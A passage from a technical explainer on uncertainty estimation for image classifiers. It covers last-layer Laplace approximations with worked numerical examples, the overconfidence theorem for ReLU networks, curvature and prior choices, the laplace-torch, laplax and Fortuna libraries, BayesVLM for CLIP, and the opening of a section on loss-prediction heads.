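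$$p(y=1\mid\phi,\mathcal D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v}}\right).$$

When the variance is zero, this returns the plain prediction, and as the variance grows with $m$ unchanged, the probability moves towards one half.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) report in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that the last step improves the result in practice, although it isn't strictly needed because computers can evaluate $F$ directly. They suggest that it helps because $\sigma$ has thicker tails than $F$.

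A common extension to several classes divides each logit by its own square root before applying the softmax. It ignores correlations between the logits.

### A worked example with one feature

Take a two-class problem with a single feature $x$ and no bias. The training set has ten points at $x=+1$ labelled 1 and ten at $x=-1$ labelled 0, and the prior precision is 1. By symmetry all twenty points have the same loss, so

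$$\mathcal L(w)=20\log\bigl(1+e^{-w}\bigr)+\tfrac12w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w=20/(1+e^{w})$. The solution is $\hat w\approx2.128$, since $e^{2.128}\approx8.398$ and $20/9.398\approx2.128$. Without weight decay there would be no solution, because a larger $w$ would always fit these points better.

At $x=1$, the trained model gives class 1 a probability of $\sigma(2.128)=0.894$. Every point contributes a curvature of $0.894\times0.106=0.0951$, and the prior adds 1:

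$$A=20\times0.0951+1=2.902,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{2.902}=0.345 .$$

The weight has a standard deviation of 0.59. About a third of the curvature comes from the prior, as expected with only twenty data points.

For a new point at $x=1$, the logit has mean 2.128 and variance 0.345. Dividing the mean by $\sqrt{1+0.3927\times0.345}=1.066$ shrinks the logit to 1.997 and lowers the probability from 0.894 to 0.88. The correction is small, as it should be where the model was trained on ten examples.

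Further out, both the logit and its standard deviation grow in proportion to $x$. Once $x$ is large, the 1 under the square root no longer matters, and the corrected logit levels off at

$$\frac{2.128}{\sqrt{0.3927\times0.345}}\approx5.78 .$$

The probability approaches 0.997, compared with 1 for the plain model. A confidence of 0.997 is still very high for a point that may be a thousand times further out than any training example.

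Much of the remaining doubt comes from the approximations. The problem has only one weight, so numerical integration can check each step.

| Method | Probability at $x=1$ | Limit for large $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weight only | 0.894 | 1 |
| True posterior, averaged numerically | 0.889 | 0.999994 |
| Laplace Gaussian, averaged numerically | 0.881 | 0.99986 |
| Laplace Gaussian, without the last probit step | 0.895 | 0.99986 |
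| Laplace Gaussian, full probit formula | 0.880 | 0.997 |

At $x=1$, the full formula is within 0.001 of the exact average over the Gaussian. Leaving out the last step gives 0.895, which is *more* confident than the plain model, so the observation by Mucsányi and colleagues holds here. At large $x$, the shorter version is more accurate. The logistic function becomes a step there, so the exact average is the probability that $w$ is positive, which the shorter version gets right. The full formula overstates the chance of an error by a factor of about 20 relative to the Gaussian, and by about 500 relative to the true posterior. The extra caution may be welcome, but it isn't inferred from the data.

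### Adding a feature that never varied in training

The Laplace approximation has a much larger effect when a new image differs from the training images in a direction they never covered. Suppose the head separates cats from dogs and has a second feature that responds to wheels. None of the twenty training images contain wheels, so this feature is 0 for all of them.

The cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on the second weight at all. Only weight decay acts on it, so its MAP value is 0, its curvature is 1 and its variance equals the prior variance:

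$$\hat\theta=\begin{pmatrix}2.128\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}2.902&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.345&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The next image, a toy dog on wheels, has features $(1,3)$. The plain logit is still 2.128 because the second weight is zero, so the plain probability is still 0.894. But the variance of the logit is now $1^2\times0.345+3^2\times1=9.345$. The square root becomes $\sqrt{1+0.3927\times9.345}=2.161$, the logit shrinks to 0.985, and the probability drops to 0.73.

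| Features | Logit | Variance of the logit | Plain probability | Probit formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.13 | 0.345 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| (3, 0) | 6.38 | 3.10 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| (10, 0) | 21.28 | 34.5 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| (1, 1) | 2.13 | 1.34 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| (1, 3) | 2.13 | 9.34 | 0.894 | 0.728 |
| (1, 10) | 2.13 | 100 | 0.894 | 0.583 |

Moving ten units along the familiar direction makes the head's prediction nearly certain, while moving the same distance along the unfamiliar direction brings the predicted probability most of the way to one half.

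The result is almost the same if the feature is only nearly constant. If it had taken the values +0.1 and −0.1 equally often within each class, the training data would have added a curvature of only $20\times0.0951\times0.01=0.019$, and the variance of its weight would be 0.98 instead of 1.

The probability of 0.73 at $(1,3)$ depends heavily on the prior. With the same trained weights, computing the covariance with a prior precision of 0.1 gives 0.59, and a precision of 10 gives 0.86. We can't tell from the data which precision is right, because the data contain no information about the second weight. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, with the trained weights held fixed, widening the prior never raises a two-class head's confidence, and that a very narrow prior restores the plain prediction.

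*Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses the same effect deliberately. It adds hidden units to a trained network and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The network's predictions stay the same, but the zero weights have a variance, which adds to the output's uncertainty. It then trains the new units to respond to outliers.

### Overconfidence far from the training data

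The one-feature example is a simple case of a general theorem, which builds on Hein and colleagues' result that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident far from the training data.

As long as no ReLU unit switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\delta$. This traces a straight line away from the origin. Each region is convex, so the line can't return to one it has left. After some point it must stay in a single region forever, and there the logits are

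$$z(\delta x)=\delta\,Vx+a$$

for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the softmax approaches certainty. The proof requires that no region has a $V$ with two identical rows, since two classes could then stay tied. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. Temperature scaling does not help, because a growing gap divided by a constant still grows.

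The theorem of Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig from 2020 concerns a two-class head with weights $\theta$ on top of a fixed ReLU network. If $\theta$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then for any input $x$ the confidence from the probit formula satisfies

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\text{confidence}(\delta x)\;\le\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

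where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, meaning the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain.

The proof uses the last region, where the features are $\delta Ux+c$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and vector $c$. For large $\delta$, the logit has mean about $\delta\,\mu^\top Ux$ and standard deviation about $\delta\sqrt{(Ux)^\top\Sigma\,(Ux)}$. The factor $\delta$ cancels in the probit formula, so the corrected logit approaches a constant. That constant's numerator is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert Ux\rVert$ and its denominator is at least $\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\,\lVert Ux\rVert$, so $\lVert Ux\rVert$ cancels from the resulting bound.

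The result assumes two classes, features from a fixed ReLU network, a covariance that is positive in every direction, and the probit formula. The Gaussian need not come from a Laplace approximation or even be a posterior. If the feature network has no bias terms, the confidence also stays below its limit beyond some distance. The probit formula is the least important condition. Averaging exactly over the Gaussian also gives a limit below one as long as the features keep growing, because some share of the sampled weights always favours the other class.

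### How close to one the bound can be

In the two-feature example, $\lVert\mu\rVert=2.128$ and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)=0.345$, so the bound is 0.997. The head's confidence reaches this bound along the first feature but levels off at 0.75 along the direction $(1,3)$. The theorem gives a single bound for all directions, so it must hold for the one where confidence levels off highest.

More training data can weaken the bound. With a thousand points on each side instead of ten, the MAP weight rises to 5.83 and its variance falls to 0.147. The corrected logit then levels off at 24.3, which puts the bound about 3 in 100 billion below one. The theorem still holds, but a user couldn't distinguish this head's confidence from certainty. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) acknowledges that the bound can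 be loose.

Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments for their 2020 theorem gave mixed results. They trained networks to separate two similar CIFAR-10 classes, then tested them on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. A last-layer Laplace approximation reduced average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. But it also reduced confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The test also favoured the method, because they had chosen the prior variance partly to lower the network's confidence on noise.

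In the ten-class tests, which the theorem doesn't cover, the noise was multiplied by 2,000. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the last-layer method's average confidence on this noise was 17.4%, compared with 98.7% for the plain network. But for the network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the last-layer method's confidence was still 99.9%, and its AUROC for telling the noise from real digits was 0.096, far worse than guessing. A Gaussian over all layers did much better on MNIST, with a confidence of 55.6% and an AUROC of 0.973, but it did worse than the last-layer version on the CIFAR-10 noise.

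The follow-up paper traces the problem to the standard deviation of the logit, which grows no faster than the mean. It fixes this by adding a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation outgrows the mean and the confidence falls to an even split between the classes. The added process is close to zero near the training data and leaves the average logits unchanged.

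It is less clear how much this matters for photographs, because their pixel values are bounded. A Vision Transformer is also not a ReLU network. It usually ends with a normalisation step that bounds the length of its feature vector, so even a linear head on top of it has bounded logits. For such backbones, the two-feature example is a better guide than the theorem, because an unfamiliar image is more likely to produce an unusual combination of features than an extremely long feature vector.

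### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumed that the trained weights are a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If they are not, the term $g^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$ remains in the Taylor expansion, and the best-fitting Gaussian is centred at $\hat\theta-A^{-1}g$ instead of $\hat\theta$. This can happen when training of the head stops early, and it also happens when the prior doesn't match the weight decay used in training. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes using pretrained weights in place of the true MAP estimate as a common approximation. In the one-feature example, raising the prior precision from 1 to 10 moves the peak of the posterior from 2.13 to 0.67. A Gaussian centred on the pretrained weight would stay at 2.13, more than five of its own standard deviations from the peak.

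The Laplace approximation assumes that the posterior has a single mode, or peak. This is exactly true for a linear softmax head on fixed features. The curvature of $\mathcal L$ is at least $\alpha$ in every direction at every setting of the weights, so $\mathcal L$ has only one minimum. Gillis and Trappenberg list the assumption among the limitations of last-layer Laplace, but the objection applies to the network as a whole. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives the same predictions at a different point in weight space, and separate training runs can end in minima that make different predictions. A head with its own hidden layer would have the same problem.

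The Gaussian shape is only approximate, even for a linear head. In the one-feature example, the true posterior is lopsided, because a weight that is too small fits all twenty points badly, while one that is too large only increases the weight-decay penalty. Relative to the peak, the Gaussian is 16 times too high at $w=0$ and nearly 6 times too low at $w=4.26$, the same distance on the other side. More data usually makes a posterior more Gaussian, but not when the classes are perfectly separable. With 2,000 points, the posterior in this example is about as lopsided as with 20, judging by the third derivative of the loss relative to its curvature. This could matter for heads on strong backbones, which often separate their training classes almost perfectly. The approximation is exact in directions that the data don't constrain, because the posterior there is the Gaussian prior.

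Treating the features as fixed fails when the training data leave real doubt about what the features should be. The toy dog on wheels received lower confidence only because the backbone had a feature that responded to the wheels.

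## Choices of curvature, prior and prediction, and the software that offers them

Fitting a Laplace approximation to a head requires choosing how much of the curvature matrix to store, how precise to make the prior, and how to turn uncertain weights into class probabilities. With few classes, one can store the whole matrix. Ten classes and 768 features give 7,680 weights, whose full covariance takes up 236 MB at 32-bit precision. With 1,000 classes it takes up 2.4 terabytes, so one has to discard most of it.

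### Full, diagonal and Kronecker-factored curvature

The sizes below are for a head with 768 features and 1,000 classes, without biases.

| Form | Numbers stored | Memory at 32 bits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 590 billion | 2.4 TB | Nothing |
| Low rank, 100 directions | 77 million | 307 MB | Curvature in all other directions |
| KFAC | 1.6 million | 6.4 MB | Links between an image's features and the head's confidence on it |
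| Diagonal | 768,000 | 3.1 MB | Correlations between weights |

The diagonal form keeps one number per weight. For the weight that connects feature $j$ to class $k$, this number is $\alpha+\sum_n p_{nk}(1-p_{nk})\,\phi_{nj}^2$. Treating the weights as independent causes errors when features occur together. Suppose a head separates cats from dogs using one feature for pointed ears and one for whiskers, and every training image has either both, $(1,1)$, or neither, $(-1,-1)$. The training data then constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If the data add a curvature of 10 and the prior precision is 1, the two forms are

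$$A_{\text{full}}=\begin{pmatrix}11&10\\10&11\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{diag}}=\begin{pmatrix}11&0\\0&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a new image with both features, the variance of the logit is 0.095 with the full matrix and 0.18 with the diagonal one. An image with pointed ears and no whiskers, $(1,-1)$, has a combination of features that is absent from the training data. The variance for this image rises to 2 with the full matrix but stays at 0.18 with the diagonal one, which doesn't account for how the features occur together.

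KFAC stores one matrix for the features and one for the classes. The exact curvature from the data is a sum of Kronecker products, one per training image, and KFAC replaces the sum with a single product:

$$\sum_{n}S_n\otimes\phi_n\phi_n^\top\;\approx\;C\otimes F,\qquad C=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_n S_n,\qquad F=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_n\phi_n\phi_n^\top .$$

KFAC handles the ears and whiskers correctly, because $F$ records that the two features occur together, but it loses the link between features and confidence. For example, suppose a two-class head is trained on 1,000 images. Half of them activate only feature 1 and get a confidence of 0.99, and the other half activate only feature 2 and get a confidence of 0.7. Each active feature has a value of 1. The exact curvature is 5 for the first weight and 105 for the second. KFAC gives 55 for both, which greatly understates the uncertainty about the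 first weight.

The low-rank form keeps only the directions of largest curvature and uses the prior for the rest, so it overstates the variance in directions that the data constrain weakly.

### Adding the prior and getting the logit covariance

The posterior precision under KFAC is $C\otimes F+\alpha I$, and Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out that this sum is no longer a Kronecker product. A common shortcut adds part of the prior to each matrix:

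$$\tilde C=C+\sqrt{\alpha}\,I,\qquad \tilde F=F+\sqrt{\alpha}\,I,\qquad \Sigma\approx\tilde C^{-1}\otimes\tilde F^{-1}.$$

For a linear head, the covariance of the logits is then very simple:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z)=\bigl(\phi^\top\tilde F^{-1}\phi\bigr)\,\tilde C^{-1}.$$

The number in brackets measures how unfamiliar the features are. The matrix $\tilde C^{-1}$ is the same for every image, so an unfamiliar image raises the variances of all the logits by the same factor. For example, wheels in an image can't raise the variance of the "truck" logit by a larger factor than that of the "dog" logit.

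The shortcut also makes some variances too small, because multiplying out $\tilde C\otimes\tilde F$ gives the correct terms plus $\sqrt\alpha\,(C\otimes I+I\otimes F)$. For example, $F$ is zero in a feature direction that never occurred in training. If $C$ is 4 in some class direction and $\alpha=1$, the precision for that pair of directions should be 1, but the shortcut gives 5, so the variance is a fifth of what it should be.

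One can avoid this error by computing the eigenvectors of both matrices. If $F$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $f_i$, and $C$ has eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $c_j$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z)=\sum_j\left(\sum_i\frac{(u_i^\top\phi)^2}{f_ic_j+\alpha}\right)v_jv_j^\top .$$

This adds the prior exactly and lets the relative variances of the classes differ between images. The eigenvectors need computing only once, for one 768 × 768 matrix and one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

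### Choosing the prior precision

The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the training labels, averaged over the prior on the weights. One can compute it for several values of the prior precision $\alpha$ and keep the value that makes the observed labels most probable. The Laplace approximation to its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\alpha)\approx\underbrace{\sum_n\log p(y_n\mid\phi_n,\hat\theta)}_{\text{fit}}\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2\;-\;\frac12\sum_i\log\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\alpha}\Bigr),$$

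where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the curvature from the data. Under KFAC they are the products $f_ic_j$, so the last sum is cheap.

When one compares models and retrains each of them, a more flexible model improves the fit and pays for it in the last term, which grows with the number of directions that the data had to pin down. In post-hoc use the trained weights stay fixed, so the fit doesn't change and only the other two terms compete. A large $\alpha$ makes the trained weights look implausibly big. A small $\alpha$ spreads the prior over many weights that the data then rule out. The two balance where

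$$\alpha\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is roughly the number of weights that the data determine.

In the earlier one-feature example, the trained weight is 2.128 and the data add a curvature of 1.902. The balance is at $\alpha\approx0.20$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to this value reduces the weight penalty from 2.26 to 0.45 and raises the complexity penalty from 0.53 to 1.18. For the toy dog on wheels, the lower precision reduces the probability from 0.73 to 0.62.

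No training image had wheels, so this result depends on using the marginal likelihood to extrapolate the plausible size of the wheel weight from the size of the other weight. A separate prior precision for each weight would not help. The wheel weight is zero and the data give it no curvature, so both penalties are zero whatever its prior precision.

The alternative is to choose $\alpha$ on held-out labelled images, usually by minimising NLL. This takes fairly little compute with a frozen backbone, because the features and the curvature from the data don't depend on $\alpha$. However, held-out images from the same source also lack wheels, so they don't test how the head handles them. The method can also end up acting as temperature scaling. If the head is overconfident on ordinary images, a smaller $\alpha$ softens its predictions and improves the NLL, even if the extra variance has little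 to do with missing data. If a two-class head is underconfident, the best $\alpha$ is the largest one tried, because the probit formula can only lower confidence, and this switches the Laplace approximation off.

### Why the prior often matters more than the form of curvature

If a feature never occurred in training, the full matrix, the diagonal and KFAC with the prior added exactly all give its weights a variance of $1/\alpha$. The toy dog's probability therefore depends on $\alpha$ and not on the form of curvature. In directions that thousands of images cover, all three forms usually give variances too small to affect the prediction. The form of curvature matters more when familiar features occur in a new combination. In the example with the ears and whiskers, the diagonal variance was 11 times too small.

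There is little experimental evidence on this. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, fitted a small network to noisy points from a sine wave and compared ways of tuning it. The table shows its NLL (lower is better) when they predicted with a linear approximation of the network.

| Curvature | Marginal likelihood, grid search | NLL, grid search | Marginal likelihood, gradient descent | NLL, gradient descent |
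|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, full | 1.53 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| All layers, full | 0.85 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| All layers, diagonal | 0.77 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 2.58 |
| All layers, low rank | 0.94 | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With grid search, switching the tuning objective changed the diagonal form's NLL by 1.35, while the diagonal and full forms differed by at most 0.68. But after gradient descent on NLL, the diagonal form was far worse than the other three forms, which were nearly equal. Gradient descent also tuned the regression's noise level, so those results don't isolate the effect of the prior.

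Weber and colleagues write that tuning on a predictive score often gives better predictions, while tuning on the marginal likelihood takes less computation. In their own grid searches, however, the marginal likelihood gave the better NLL in three of four cases. One toy regression is not enough evidence to draw a conclusion about image classifiers, but it is a reason to try more than one tuning method before a more elaborate curvature matrix.

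### From uncertain weights to class probabilities

The most direct method is to draw, say, 100 weight matrices from the Gaussian, apply each to the features, and average the softmax outputs. The sampled heads can be reused for every image, like a small ensemble. For 1,000 classes they take up 307 MB, and each image requires 77 million multiplications, which is few compared with the billions in a ViT-Base backbone. But the averaged probabilities are noisy, and with 100 samples their standard error can be as high as 0.05.

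Sampling the logits gives the same distribution for a single image, because the logits of a linear head are exactly Gaussian. With the factored KFAC covariance, one computes a matrix square root $L$ of $\tilde C^{-1}$ once. Each sample is then

$$z=\hat W\phi+\sqrt{\phi^\top\tilde F^{-1}\phi}\;L\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat W$ is the trained weight matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a vector of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers.

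The multi-class probit formula shrinks each logit according to its own variance and needs no samples, but it leaves out the correlations between logits, which can make its probabilities wrong. Suppose three logits have means 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 4, and always move up and down by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the softmax output, so the correct average probability for the first class is 0.67, the softmax of the means, but the formula gives 0.55. A milder version of this error affects every softmax head, since only the prior limits a shift shared by all classes. The error matters little with many classes, because the shared shift then contributes only a small part of each logit's variance.

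The formula's prediction can also change when the same number is added to every logit, which should make no difference. For two logits with means 2 and 1 and variances 4 and 0, the formula shrinks the first mean to 1.25 and still predicts the first class. After 10 is added to both means, it shrinks the first from 12 to 7.5 and predicts the second class with a probability of about 0.97.

A pairwise version, one of the options in laplax, fixes both problems by using only differences between logits:

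$$p_i\approx\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\mu_k-\mu_i}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}(\Sigma_{kk}+\Sigma_{ii}-2\Sigma_{ik})}}\right)} .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the logits. The pairwise version needs the covariances as well as the variances, and its computation grows with the square of the number of classes.

The Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors with one positive parameter per class. For $K$ classes and logit variances $\sigma_k^2$, the parameters are

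$$\beta_k=\frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\left(1-\frac2K+\frac{e^{\mu_k}}{K^2}\sum_{c}e^{-\mu_c}\right),$$

and the predicted probability of class $k$ is $\beta_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. A benefit is that the Dirichlet also shows how much the probabilities themselves could vary. A weakness is that if all the variances are equal, they cancel, and the prediction no longer depends on them. The version in laplax therefore first rescales the means and variances by the total variance. Weber and colleagues report that the bridge often gives the best-calibrated probabilities when variances are large.

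### The 450 GB obstacle on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues used a last-layer KFAC Laplace approximation in their benchmark and chose the prior variance by cross-validation. On CIFAR-10 they computed the Gaussian over the logits. On ImageNet this would have needed about 450 GB of GPU memory, so they sampled weights instead.

They attribute the memory to the network's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every uncertain weight. In the source code of laplace, the PyTorch library that Daxberger and colleagues introduced, the general routine for a Gaussian over the logits computes $J\Sigma J^\top$. The function that builds $J$ fills in a dense array of images × classes × weights, which can get this large even for the last layer. The ResNet-50 in the benchmark has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its head has 2,049,000 weights and biases. One image's Jacobian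 has 2 billion entries and takes up 8.2 GB, so about 55 images would fill 450 GB.

Nearly all those entries are zeros. The logit of class $k$ depends only on the weights of class $k$, and its derivative with respect to them is the feature vector itself. The Jacobian is therefore $J=I\otimes\phi^\top$, and

$$J\,(\tilde C^{-1}\otimes\tilde F^{-1})\,J^\top=\bigl(\phi^\top\tilde F^{-1}\phi\bigr)\,\tilde C^{-1},$$

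which is the formula for the logit covariance from above. A linear head can avoid the obstacle completely. The two KFAC matrices take up 21 MB, and each image needs 4 MB for its logit covariance, or 4 kB if only the variances matter. In laplace, setting `diagonal_output=True` computes only the variances, and the documentation recommends it for diagonal and KFAC heads with many outputs.

Sampling weights was also a valid workaround, since for a linear head it produces the same distribution over logits, apart from sampling noise.

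### laplace-torch

The library installs under the name laplace-torch. A last-layer approximation takes a few lines:

```python
from laplace import Laplace

settings = dict(link_approx="probit", pred_type="glm")

head = Laplace(model, "classification",
               hessian_structure="kron",
               subset_of_weights="last_layer")
head.fit(train_batches)
head.optimize_prior_precision(
    val_loader=val_batches, method="gridsearch", **settings)

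probs = head(images, **settings)
```

The `fit` call passes once through the training data and adds up the curvature. The next call tests different prior precisions on the validation set. The last line computes the Gaussian over the logits (`"glm"`) and applies the probit formula. Setting `pred_type="nn"` samples weights instead. `link_approx` also accepts `"mc"` for sampling logits and `"bridge"` for the Laplace bridge.

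According to the laplace library's *Introduction*, last-layer KFAC is the default, but the quick-start example there uses a diagonal approximation over all the weights. The maintainers warn that "one should not expect Laplace to work automatically" and advise experimenting with the settings. They also ask users to tune the prior with the same prediction method they will use later.

The prior precision in laplace defaults to 1. The library's default tuning method maximises the marginal likelihood, and it also offers a grid search over 100 values between $10^{-4}$ and $10^4$. The documentation equates the prior precision with weight decay, but if the training loss was averaged over ImageNet-1k's 1.3 million images, entering the weight-decay coefficient directly gives a precision that is too small by that factor.

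Fitting the curvature on cached features avoids running the backbone again. One can pass the linear head alone as the model, give `fit` a data loader of those features, and set `subset_of_weights="all"`, since the head is now the whole model.

PyPI, the Python package index, lists version 0.2.2.1 of laplace, which requires Python 3.9 and PyTorch 2.0 or later. Judging by the tool versions in its build record, it was released around late 2024, so it is worth testing with a current version of PyTorch before relying on it.

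### laplax and Fortuna

laplax is a library for JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing. It never needs to store the curvature matrix, because it works with a function that multiplies the matrix by any given vector. It has no separate last-layer mode. The user passes only the last layer's weights as the parameters and treats the rest of the network as fixed.

When Weber and colleagues presented laplax in 2025, it offered full, diagonal and low-rank curvature, and they were still working on KFAC. A ten-class head does not need KFAC, because the full matrix fits in memory. For a 1,000-class head the full matrix is too large, leaving only the low-rank form and the diagonal form, which misses unfamiliar combinations of features. But laplax offers more prediction formulas than laplace-torch, and all its functions are differentiable, so gradient descent can tune several settings at once.

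Fortuna also runs on JAX, with models written in Flax. The user supplies a function that labels each layer "frozen" or "trainable", and Fortuna fits the posterior only to the trainable layers. It can first train the network to find the MAP estimate or start from a saved checkpoint, which suits a pretrained backbone. The Laplace class in Fortuna's *Laplace approximation* has one option, on by default, which tunes the prior variance. This makes it simple to use, but comparing forms of curvature requires one of the other libraries.

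### Models without a class head

CLIP and SigLIP classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a husky", and choosing the text with the highest cosine similarity. They have no layer with one row of weights per class, so BayesVLM, the method of Baumann and colleagues, puts its Gaussian over the last linear layer of each encoder, which projects the features into the space shared by images and texts.

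CLIP poses a difficulty because its training loss doesn't treat training examples independently. The model has to match each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and each caption to its own image among all the images. Baumann and colleagues split this into two models. To compute the curvature for the image projection, they hold the text embeddings fixed, so the captions act like classes in an ordinary softmax head. They do the reverse for the text projection. This split ignores how the two sets of weights vary together, and they found the missing part of the curvature to be moderate in size.

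KFAC approximates the curvature using two matrices. One contains the features from the image encoder, and the other includes the derivative of the step that scales each embedding to length one. That step makes the logits nonlinear in the weights, so the GGN only approximates the Hessian, whereas the two are equal for an ordinary linear head.

For a new image, the embedding has a Gaussian distribution whose covariance follows the same KFAC formula as the logits above. With means $\mu_g$ and $\mu_h$ for the image and text embeddings and variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_h^2$ for their entries, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

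$$\frac{\sum_i\mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_{g,i}^2+\sigma_{g,i}^2)}\;\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_{h,i}^2+\sigma_{h,i}^2)}} .$$

Uncertainty about the image makes the first square root larger, which shrinks the image's similarity to every text by the same factor. If the image's mean embedding has length one and its variances add up to 0.25, similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 become 0.268 and 0.241. If the model multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax, the gap between the two logits falls from 3 to 2.7. The effect resembles temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image. BayesVLM also computes the variance of each similarity and applies the probit formula.

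Baumann and colleagues estimated the curvature from 327,000 image-text pairs in LAION-400M, the dataset used to train the OpenCLIP model they tested. They chose the prior precision by marginal likelihood. They minimised NLL on ImageNet validation images to choose the constant that compensates for the small sample. They also repeated the estimate with pairs from another dataset, CC12M, to imitate a model whose training data is secret. The table gives the ECE in per cent on seven datasets that the model was not fine-tuned on.

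| Dataset | Plain CLIP | Temperature scaling | BayesVLM | BayesVLM with CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.59 | 5.51 | 4.22 | 3.84 |
| Food-101 | 3.91 | 4.74 | 1.69 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.31 | 3.07 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.20 | 4.80 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| UCF101 | 11.52 | 3.61 | 3.57 | 3.83 |
| SUN397 | 8.71 | 2.67 | 2.06 | 3.89 |

The comparison with temperature scaling is reasonably fair, since both methods fit one number on ImageNet validation images. BayesVLM has the lower ECE on all seven datasets, although its lead on UCF101 may not hold, because the paper also reports 3.77 for the same setting. The two methods are about equal in NLL, though temperature scaling is better on Flowers-102, at 1.67 against 1.73. Accuracy hardly changes except on UCF101, where it rises from 59.8% to 61.4%.

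Replacing the training data with CC12M lowered the ECE on five datasets. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, it nearly doubled the ECE, and temperature scaling then did better. A stand-in dataset can work well, but the results are worth checking on images from the intended use. For SigLIP, whose training data are proprietary, Baumann and colleagues used LAION-400M instead and report competitive results.

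The extra running time was under 5% for the base-size CLIP model and under 1% for the largest. Baumann and colleagues also used the uncertainty to choose which labelled images to fine-tune on. Their scores estimate how much each label would reduce the model's uncertainty. Choosing images by these scores beat selecting them at random or by the entropy of the plain predictions. A stronger baseline picked uncertain test images by entropy, then took the training image most similar to each. On two of the target datasets it reached about the same accuracy as BayesVLM, but one of the BayesVLM scores consistently gave a lower NLL.

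## MLP heads that predict the model's own error

Unlike a last-layer Laplace approximation, a loss-prediction head, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), learns directly from the classifier's mistakes. It trains on labelled images, for which the classifier's loss is known, and then estimates the loss for unlabelled images.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

In decision theory, the risk of a decision is its expected loss, so an uncertainty estimate can be a forecast of that loss. *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023) sums this up as "uncertainty quantification is loss prediction". The meaning of the forecast depends on the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the probability of an error. For a regression model that predicts the correct mean, the expected squared error is the variance of the target.

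For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the loss on an image with true class $y$ is $\ell=-\log p_y$. The simplest way to train a head $u$ is to minimise its squared error over the training images:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\bigl(u(\phi_n)-\ell_n\bigr)^2 .$$

The head can't match every loss exactly, because images with the same features can have different labels. To find the best output for a given $\phi$, let $\bar\ell$ be the average loss over all images with those features. Then

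$$\mathbb E\bigl[(u-\ell)^2\mid\phi\bigr]=(u-\bar\ell)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\ell\mid\phi).$$

The cross term disappears because $\ell-\bar\ell$ averages to zero. The head's output affects only $(u-\bar\ell)^2$, so the best output is $u=\bar\ell$, the expected loss given the features.

This expected loss has two sources. If a share $q_k$ of the images with features $\phi$ belong to class $k$, then

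$$\bar\ell=-\sum_kq_k\log p_k=\underbrace{-\sum_kq_k\log q_k}_{\text{ambiguity of the label}}+\underbrace{\sum_kq_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{error in the probabilities}} .$$

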